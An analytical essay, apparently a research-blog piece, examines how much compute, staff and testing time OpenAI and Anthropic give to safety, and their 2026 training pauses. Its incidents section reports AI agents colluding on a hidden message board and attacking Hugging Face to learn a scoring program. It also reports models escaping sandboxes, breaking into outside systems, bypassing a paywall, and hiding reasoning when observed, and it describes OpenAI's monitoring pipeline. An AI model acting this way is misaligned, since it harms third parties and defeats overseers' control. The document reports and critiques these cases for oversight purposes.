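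The words "to date" tie the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose it had 100 chips that July, gave 20 of them to alignment for four years, and doubled its total every year. Alignment's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, though even that share would be generous for a team of a few dozen people.

The team apparently never got even the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it had received nothing close to that share. OpenAI gave it far less in the regular budget, which managers revised every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was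 among those involved in the decisions.

One of these people said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest at the end. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't strictly broken its promise after ten months. OpenAI could also have argued that the pledge covered every team's work on the problem, since the announcement mentioned that many teams would contribute. But to support that argument it would have to give the total computing power for all those teams, and it didn't reply when Kahn asked for comment.

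In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But according to one of Kahn's sources, more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

### Why Leike left

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in the middle of May 2024. The company then disbanded their team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike explained in a series of posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. Sutskever was much more positive, at least in public, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI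 that was both safe and beneficial.

Five of Kahn's sources thought the shortage had become worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, Altman returned, and Sutskever stopped coming to work. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the cause was partly office politics rather than a considered decision about safety, and a public commitment depended on one executive's standing with his colleagues.

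Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. But they agreed with each other and with Leike, who wrote under his own name when people who left OpenAI and criticised it could lose their equity under its exit agreements. What the sources said about computing power is therefore fairly safe to believe.

Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division so that they wouldn't be isolated. Holmes thought that critics had good reason to be sceptical, though he titled his piece *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

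There is a decent argument for moving alignment researchers from a separate team to the teams that train models, because they can influence the training there, whereas a separate team may only write papers about it. But a separate team has a budget that people can compare with what the company promised. Once its members are spread across the company, outsiders can't count them, and managers may not be able to either.

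### Computing power in 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that it had moved 5 to 10% of its computing power from training new models to safety. In August, Altman had told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute", as thezvi records.

Chen's figure is an increase of 5 to 10 percentage points in safety's share of computing power, not the total share. If safety had 2% before, it would now have between 7% and 12%, and if it had 15%, it would now have between 20% and 25%. Either would be a large shift. Added to the 5% that Gan's model assumes for safety research, the same increase would at least double the share. But some of the computing power may go to monitoring models rather than to research on how to align them.

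Figures for foundational research don't show how much safety receives, though people sometimes mistake them for a safety share. In February 2026, Chen was answering complaints that OpenAI had neglected long-term research in favour of ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes him as saying that "foundational research" still got the majority of the company's computing power and investment. Foundational research includes making models more capable, so a company could use 90% of its chips for it and none for alignment.

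A second 20% figure, unrelated to the Superalignment pledge, appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had begun to monitor its strongest models much more closely. Detectors that need little computing power examine a model's internal activity token by token and pass anything suspicious to a series of increasingly capable AI agents. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company requires this for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools.

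OpenAI's AI safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI pays for it instead of charging customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this isn't 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. The monitoring would add only 2% to the company's total computing cost if the monitored work used a tenth of its computing power, and 10% if it used half.

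After OpenAI tightened its controls in July, Astra's allocation of chips fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI deserves some credit for holding Astra back, but its research as a whole hardly slowed.

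### Staff

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Transferring existing staff to safety research is better evidence of a company's commitment than announcing new hires, because it takes people away from capability work. A company that hires 100 safety researchers may also be hiring 500 people to make its models more capable. The size of a transfer is harder to judge without knowing how many technical staff the company has. If Anthropic moved 150 people in all, that would be 15% of a technical staff of 1,000 but only 5% of 3,000.

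Not all safety staff will work on alignment. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and it is moving research into restricted computing clusters, partly to protect its algorithmic secrets. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model makes everyone safer, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, so a company that cared only about winning would want to do it too.

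The figures for OpenAI are older and come mostly from people who left. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so the 25 people on the Superalignment team when it closed were probably no more than 3% of the staff. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that spring, told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He was counting from outside the company, and people can disagree about whose work counts as AGI safety.

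In 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. At the time, the company was shedding projects it considered side quests, including its video app, Sora. Its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers also left that year. OpenAI has now twice dissolved the group whose main job was to worry about its most dangerous future models, the first being Superalignment, though in both cases the work may have continued elsewhere in the company.

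Published research gives another rough measure. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of the world's AI research papers between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. Most of those papers came from universities, so we can't learn much about a frontier developer from the figure. A similar count of one company's papers would probably overstate the share of its research that concerns safety, because companies readily publish safety research and tend to keep their best methods for improving models secret.

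### Testing time

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. Fourteen months later, it compressed safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

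In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers often had only days to examine a new model. Some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers also often worked on an earlier version of a model than the one released.

OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly fair, since a program can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. If it took two months to discover what GPT-4 could do, a week of automated tests on a more capable model could easily miss something important.

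OpenAI's procedures were stricter by 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: OpenAI trains and studies a model in isolation, lets employees use it for practical work, and then releases it. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it tests the isolated systems by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from them. It says these requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time.

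Checking a model before employees use it is better than testing it in the week before launch, because a misaligned model can do damage inside the company before then. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that a pause should last until a developer meets a safety standard, not for a fixed period. A review that a model can fail fits that idea better than a minimum number of days would.

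David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit after three and a half years. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "springs from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed. He wants AI companies to have several layers of protection, as nuclear plants and busy airports do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

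More testing time also helps less than it used to. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a second-hand account, and OpenAI also had evidence from other tests and from its monitoring. But if the account is accurate, another month of the same tests might not have settled the question. So testing in 2026 is probably more careful than in 2024 or 2025, but the results are harder to trust.

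### Late and missing system cards

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, or model card, which describes the safety tests and their results. Outsiders have little other information about what a company tested. In 2024 and 2025, several cards arrived late.

| Model | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
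| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 2025 | About 6 weeks |

Google's reason was that it considered the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although large numbers of people could use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own card. That may well have been true, but this reasoning lets the developer decide which models the public hears about.

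When a model card is late, the company may have finished the tests on time and taken longer to write them up. But a card published six weeks after the model can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day, and the delay gives the company time to choose how to present a bad result. If the tests were complete before the release, publishing at least a short summary with the model shouldn't have been difficult.

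### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has tried to gather such evidence in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected public documents and sent eight companies a questionnaire. Eight outside experts then graded the companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, harms from current products and "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people.

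In the index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for existential safety. The existential safety grades bear most directly on the win-first view, because they suggest that even the companies with the best safety practices were trying to build AGI without a convincing plan for what to do once they had it.

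Readers should treat the grades with some caution. The experts could judge only what a company had published or chosen to tell them, so a company would score badly if it did excellent work in private, and might score well if it wrote good documents but ignored them. An overall grade also combines different problems. A chatbot that gives bad advice to teenagers and the lack of a plan for superintelligence both lower it, so a company could raise its grade by fixing only the chatbot.

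The institute campaigns against superintelligence and has a strong view about what the companies ought to do, and it chose the indicators. The experts graded independently, which helps, but they graded only those indicators. The index is most useful for comparing companies on a particular question, such as whether they let outsiders test a model before its release. It doesn't measure how many chips or people safety gets, and a C+ from December 2025 doesn't cover anything the companies did in 2026.

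### Why the figures are hard to read

Much alignment research also makes products better. According to AIwire, OpenAI's alignment researchers worked on training models with human feedback before Superalignment. The same technique made ChatGPT polite and useful enough to attract millions of customers. OpenAI could report that a very high share of its resources goes to safety if it counted all such training, even if it did only what it would have done for profit anyway, but counting none would leave out some of the most successful alignment work so far.

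Companies also define safety differently. One may include security guards for its data centres and filters for offensive pictures, while another counts only research on misaligned models. The first could report three times as many safety staff yet have fewer people working on alignment. Even within one company, the definition can change when managers rename a team.

Nobody outside the AI companies can audit most of their figures on safety staff, computing power and testing time, and the companies have more reason than ever to look both careful and fast. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they can justify only by releasing ever better models. Outside evaluators could in principle check the figures, but Mills reports that some people distrust these evaluators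 because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it.

Even perfect figures wouldn't show whether a company gives safety enough resources, because nobody knows the right share. Kokotajlo doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely at present and wants the leading companies to stop putting their computing power into better models, so for him even 50% for safety would be too little. Somebody who thinks alignment is an ordinary engineering problem might be content with 5%. Safety projects also need very different numbers of chips. The automated researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues needed only one chip to test a method, while research on a frontier model may need thousands.

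A refused request shows a company's priorities more clearly than the percentage of resources it gives to safety. When OpenAI's managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, they knew what the researchers wanted to do with them and decided that something else mattered more. A delayed release also shows priorities, because the company has a finished product and chooses not to sell it yet. Outsiders learned of the refusals only because several people risked their jobs or their shares to talk to a reporter.

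## The incidents and training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or training at least six times in 2026. Critics often say that AI companies give safety attention only after something goes wrong, while the companies say that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. These cases are the best test so far of both claims.

| Developer and time | What it held back | What came before |
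|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its model Mythos | Its own judgement that the model was too dangerous |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for release, for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training tasks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's unauthorised use of the internet |
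| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

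The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI believed it had isolated them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to share an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that its main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to find the answers to the test. This resembles a coding assistant rewriting its tests, except that hundreds of agents cooperated and they attacked another company.

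According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had been able to use a shared message board for months during training, but OpenAI detected this only after the attack. Presumably nobody was looking for conversations between agents that weren't supposed to be able to communicate. If the agents had not attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI might have kept training them the same way for much longer.

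This counts against the plan to win the race and then align the winning system in a closed laboratory. OpenAI thought its laboratory was closed and learned from an outside victim that it was not. The company has since taken two sensible precautions that it could have taken before July. It cut its frontier training off from the live internet and began to monitor its strongest models much more closely.

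### OpenAI's pause in August

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at releasing its latest models, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the decision to a model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests it. OpenAI itself cited concerns about both security and alignment (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, 2026).

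The pause covered one kind of training, and OpenAI's other research hardly slowed. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, only six days after the big training run restarted. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier, so OpenAI lost little time, if any.

By 11 September, Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company with more demand than it can serve loses less by slowing its training, because it can use the spare chips to serve people who are already waiting to pay. The shortage came after the August pause, so this doesn't mean OpenAI paused for commercial reasons.

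Siddiqui also reports that Sam Altman told employees he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies. A few days later, Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI therefore has a reason to slow down even if it doesn't expect a catastrophe, because another attack like the one in July could bring regulation or drive away customers.

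The August pause doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The large training run restarted on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent in another OpenAI training run got out onto the internet.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent got around OpenAI's controls on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September, it had also announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to OpenAI's agents having probed American government websites over the summer. Both incidents may have contributed, but in either case OpenAI acted after something had already gone wrong, which supports the usual criticism of the company.

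This pause was much broader than the one in August because it covered testing and the use of tools as well as training. Business Standard describes it as a pause of training and evaluation for most of OpenAI's capable models, and reports that OpenAI said it hurt the company's competitive position. OpenAI didn't say by how much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the agent's escape, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Neither company could have built its model in response to OpenAI's problems, but both gained some time in the lead while OpenAI dealt with them.

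OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That is closer to what Helen Toner had asked for than a fixed number of weeks. But the condition depends on OpenAI's confidence, and OpenAI had evidently been confident enough on 28 August. OpenAI didn't name a test the safeguards had to pass or an outsider who had to agree.

The full pause can't have lasted very long. By 19 November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so it must at least have restarted its testing. It had also let in outside evaluators, whom Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded". The release by itself shows only that OpenAI was satisfied, but the evaluators might eventually be able to say whether the new safeguards work.

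OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release. If GPT-6.2 was roughly GPT-6.1 with the fault repaired, customers waited between three and seven weeks longer than planned.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is some of the better evidence against the claim that safety gets attention only after an accident. Tests revealed an alignment failure before the public got the model, and OpenAI accepted the delay. The decision is less impressive because the company was in the middle of its second pause, under scrutiny from journalists and a Senate inquiry. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have shelved the same model in June.

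Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, citing AI safety. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that he called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". But they also report that nervous markets had led other companies to postpone their listings that autumn, so OpenAI may have had a business reason to wait as well.

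### Anthropic's models in other people's systems

On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September.

Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale, filed on 26 October, gives more detail. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a mistake during tests with an outside partner left the models connected to the internet, despite instructions to disable web access. In one case, an early version of a model kept trying to complete an impossible task. It found a stored password, gained administrator access to someone else's system, changed some settings and accessed a person's private data. The four failures are almost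 certainly the ones Anthropic had disclosed in July and September, although NDTV calls them "previously undisclosed".

Anthropic found no evidence that its models had coordinated with each other or tried to avoid human oversight. That makes these cases less alarming than the Hugging Face attack, where the agents organised themselves. But the sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a model could spend more than a day in systems where it didn't belong. The public first heard about the earliest cases more than three months after they happened.

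Anthropic stopped some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default (Fortune, 2026). Other training continued. Anthropic described these measures in a post on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

Fortune also reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, well before the Hugging Face attack, so not all of the extra attention came after the summer's accidents. The move may have followed an earlier incident. According to the programmer who writes Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced the model.

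Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit organisation for AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were "a good first step". He wanted predictable pacing that others could verify, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies should use the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. On 25 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall without permission to look up voter totals in Georgia. The totals were public, so the harm was slight, but it was another case of a model getting around a barrier.

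### A delay that no incident prompted

Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January. This decision is the hardest to explain for people who think that safety measures only ever follow an accident. Amodei says that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the training further if necessary. The run hadn't begun, although some headlines reported that Anthropic had halted training.

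His statement can be true even if the year's accidents contributed to the delay indirectly. In September, Amodei had given the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole field to slow down. By then, Anthropic's own models had broken into four outside systems. No particular accident caused the delay in November, but it's hard to believe that Anthropic would have raised its standard in the same way after a quiet summer. The accidents probably changed Anthropic's policy, which then led to a delay without a new accident.

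Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a clearer example. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for the public before the first of the test break-ins it later disclosed, and months before the Hugging Face attack. But the danger was mainly misuse, which a developer can detect by testing what a model can do. Misalignment is harder to detect in advance, which may be why most of the action on it came later.

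Anthropic gave two somewhat different accounts of the pretraining delay. In its prospectus, it said that it wanted to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights and other intellectual property, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) and NDTV. Five weeks later, Amodei gave the quality of the model's alignment as a second main reason in his essay. The two accounts are compatible, but only the essay presented the delay as partly a pause to work on alignment.

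Most of the company's other work continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". It also reports that the company had kept updating its best models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months. Tech Trenches says the pause applies to some newer models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. So Anthropic was holding back some models while selling others that were close to the best in the world.

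Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reports that the group's model of AI progress suggests the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model underestimates the effect, but only slightly.

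The gap is so large because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. During those six weeks, its researchers can keep improving their methods and training existing models, so the new model will start from a better recipe. The delay can therefore set Anthropic back six weeks in the race to have the next big model while hardly changing when AI becomes dangerous. Amodei's figure is the better measure of what the company gave up, and Lifland's is the better measure of how much time everybody else gained. Even so, the delay could be worth more than the time it gains, because six weeks of better security and alignment work might make the next model safer.

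### Fourteen days before a model helps build its successor

Lifland's group is more impressed by Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones than by the delay itself. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout AI's takeover of AI research, the group's forecasting model predicts that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

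If the law required the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants, one predicted delay would be about two months and the other three and a half to five months. Those estimates are generous because they assume the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. They are also medians of very wide distributions.

Lifland predicts that the 14-day wait would cause a much shorter delay than the 12 weeks Häggström calculated. Häggström did not count the work that Anthropic could still do with its older models. During a wait, the company loses only the extra help that the new assistant would have given beyond what the old one provides.

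Some evidence suggests that the rule addresses the right problem. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and found that the ability of Anthropic's models at well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and little from AI working alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check a good part of this.

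Anthropic's progress therefore sped up during the same months that it suspended tests, paused some training and called for slower frontier AI development. The summer's pauses may have kept progress from speeding up more. But anyone judging by the announcements would have expected it to slow down.

Another problem is that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety or security work and is therefore exempt. Using a new model to find errors in the company's training code, for example, could count as security work, but it would also help Anthropic train a more capable model. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days or record what the new model does during them.

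### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is useful evidence here because a company can be sued for misleading the people who buy its shares. In Anthropic's prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warns that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that new ones could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

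Investors can't infer much from the length of the list of risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks. Lawyers include anything that might later give a shareholder a reason to sue. A warning in a prospectus therefore shows that the company thinks something could happen, but gives little indication of how likely the company thinks it is.

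Anthropic warned that its safety measures could make its capabilities improve more slowly than competitors' and reduce its revenue. EconoTimes cites the pretraining delay as an example. Anthropic also told investors that its directors must weigh the company's public benefit and the people it affects alongside shareholders' interests, and that these may conflict. These warnings make the second claim, that a careful developer loses ground, in a document with legal consequences. But they describe only what could happen, and a company has reason to include them whether or not the effect is large.

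Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was disappointed by the document. He thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators but treated the rest of pacing as something the whole industry would have to do together. That agrees with the company's argument in June that a lone pause would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several developers in several countries that could check on each other (Quartz, 2026). The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted alone on 30 November goes a little further than this, but it is consistent with refusing to take a larger step alone.

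The business plan is the part of the prospectus that fits worst with pacing. Mowshowitz describes its core as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The 14-day wait slows the process that the company told investors it depends on. One could take this as proof that Anthropic is making a real sacrifice, or as a reason to expect that the wait will stay short.

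David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race to more autonomous AI "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety". Shareholders can't easily make the company race faster, though, because the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. It must pay for the chips whether or not it trains on them. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it can afford a six-week delay, especially as it can use the chips for something else. A two-year stop would be harder to afford.

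### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Tech Trenches makes the sceptics' case in the most detail. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see the training start in January. The company wrote the plan, postponed it, and will decide when its security and alignment are good enough. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay as a risk before Amodei presented it in his essay. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading. On this account, the company delayed only a training run that nobody outside can see and the release of some newer models.

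He still believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is an important concession from a hostile critic, and he is probably right. But his argument doesn't show how much the date moved or whether the November date was ever firm.

His point about the products is weaker than it looks. The models Anthropic sold in the autumn had finished pretraining before the delay began in November, so it couldn't have held them up. Any effect on customers will come in 2027, when the next generation of models arrives later than it otherwise would have. The releases do show that Anthropic wasn't willing to stop selling while it raised its standards.

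He also argues that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising, although he admits he can't prove that anybody timed them. This isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic releases a major model every few weeks and almost any essay it publishes will be close to a launch. We also can't learn much from the rise in Anthropic's shares on the morning of the announcement, because a large stock index was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy.

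Anthropic mostly answers the doubts by arguing that outsiders should be able to inspect its work. Amodei writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. With enough access, the embedded evaluators he proposes could check the training schedule and how the chips were used in November and December. Outside evaluators' access has so far been partial, as the redactions in METR's report illustrate.

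A commenter under StanislavKrym's post thinks an employee would expose the company if it used such a public promise as cover for racing ahead. Another, Afterimage, doubts that Amodei would give up people's trust for the small gain of a fake pause, unless superintelligence were only months away. That is plausible, but the exception is worrying, because a fake pause would do the most damage in the last few months before superintelligence, and by then people would have learned to believe the company's announcements.

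OpenAI responds to sceptics by pointing to its competition. According to Business Standard, it wants common standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems don't lose out to faster ones. Competitive pressure explains why OpenAI doesn't slow down more, but it doesn't help anyone check whether the September pause covered everything OpenAI said it did.

### How much ground the slower developers lost

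Although OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model, it was still close to the leading model at the end of November. By 19 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three behind Claude Fable 5.2, and the two models were tied on Epoch AI's capability index, according to Mowshowitz. One good release could close a three-point gap, though early users of GPT-6.2 weren't enthusiastic.

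Google gained the most that autumn, rising 11 points on the same index in about three weeks. This may be partly because developers lose ground when they slow down, but Google had been well behind the other two and could have caught up because its models were due for release, whatever its rivals were doing.

Anthropic's results are also hard to blame on caution. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He attributes the slowdown mostly to users' dislike of several Claude models, the strength of Astra and a problem with how Fable retained customers' data. He doesn't mention the tests and training that Anthropic suspended that summer. By the end of September, Opus 5.5 had put the company back in the lead.

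These events don't clearly show what happens to a developer that slows down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding something back in August and September, so each had less to fear from the other. Most of the pauses lasted only weeks and allowed other research to continue, whereas the claim that a developer loses badly by stopping was always about longer and more complete stops.

The longest case is Mythos, which Anthropic held back for about four months. If Amodei is right, that used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic had the top model again by the autumn, partly because it had kept developing new models while it held Mythos back. People who hold the win-first view expect the winner to stop its capability research for as long as its lead allows, which no frontier developer has yet done.

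## What employees and researchers say when asked

### The letter from 1,386 employees

In July 2026, about two months before Amodei's first pacing essay, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They thought people might need a way to gain time, but that competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

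The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later. They didn't specify a date or level of capability at which to use those tools, asked nothing of their own employers, and didn't say that anyone must solve alignment before building AGI. Someone who wanted to race now and slow down later could have signed the request.

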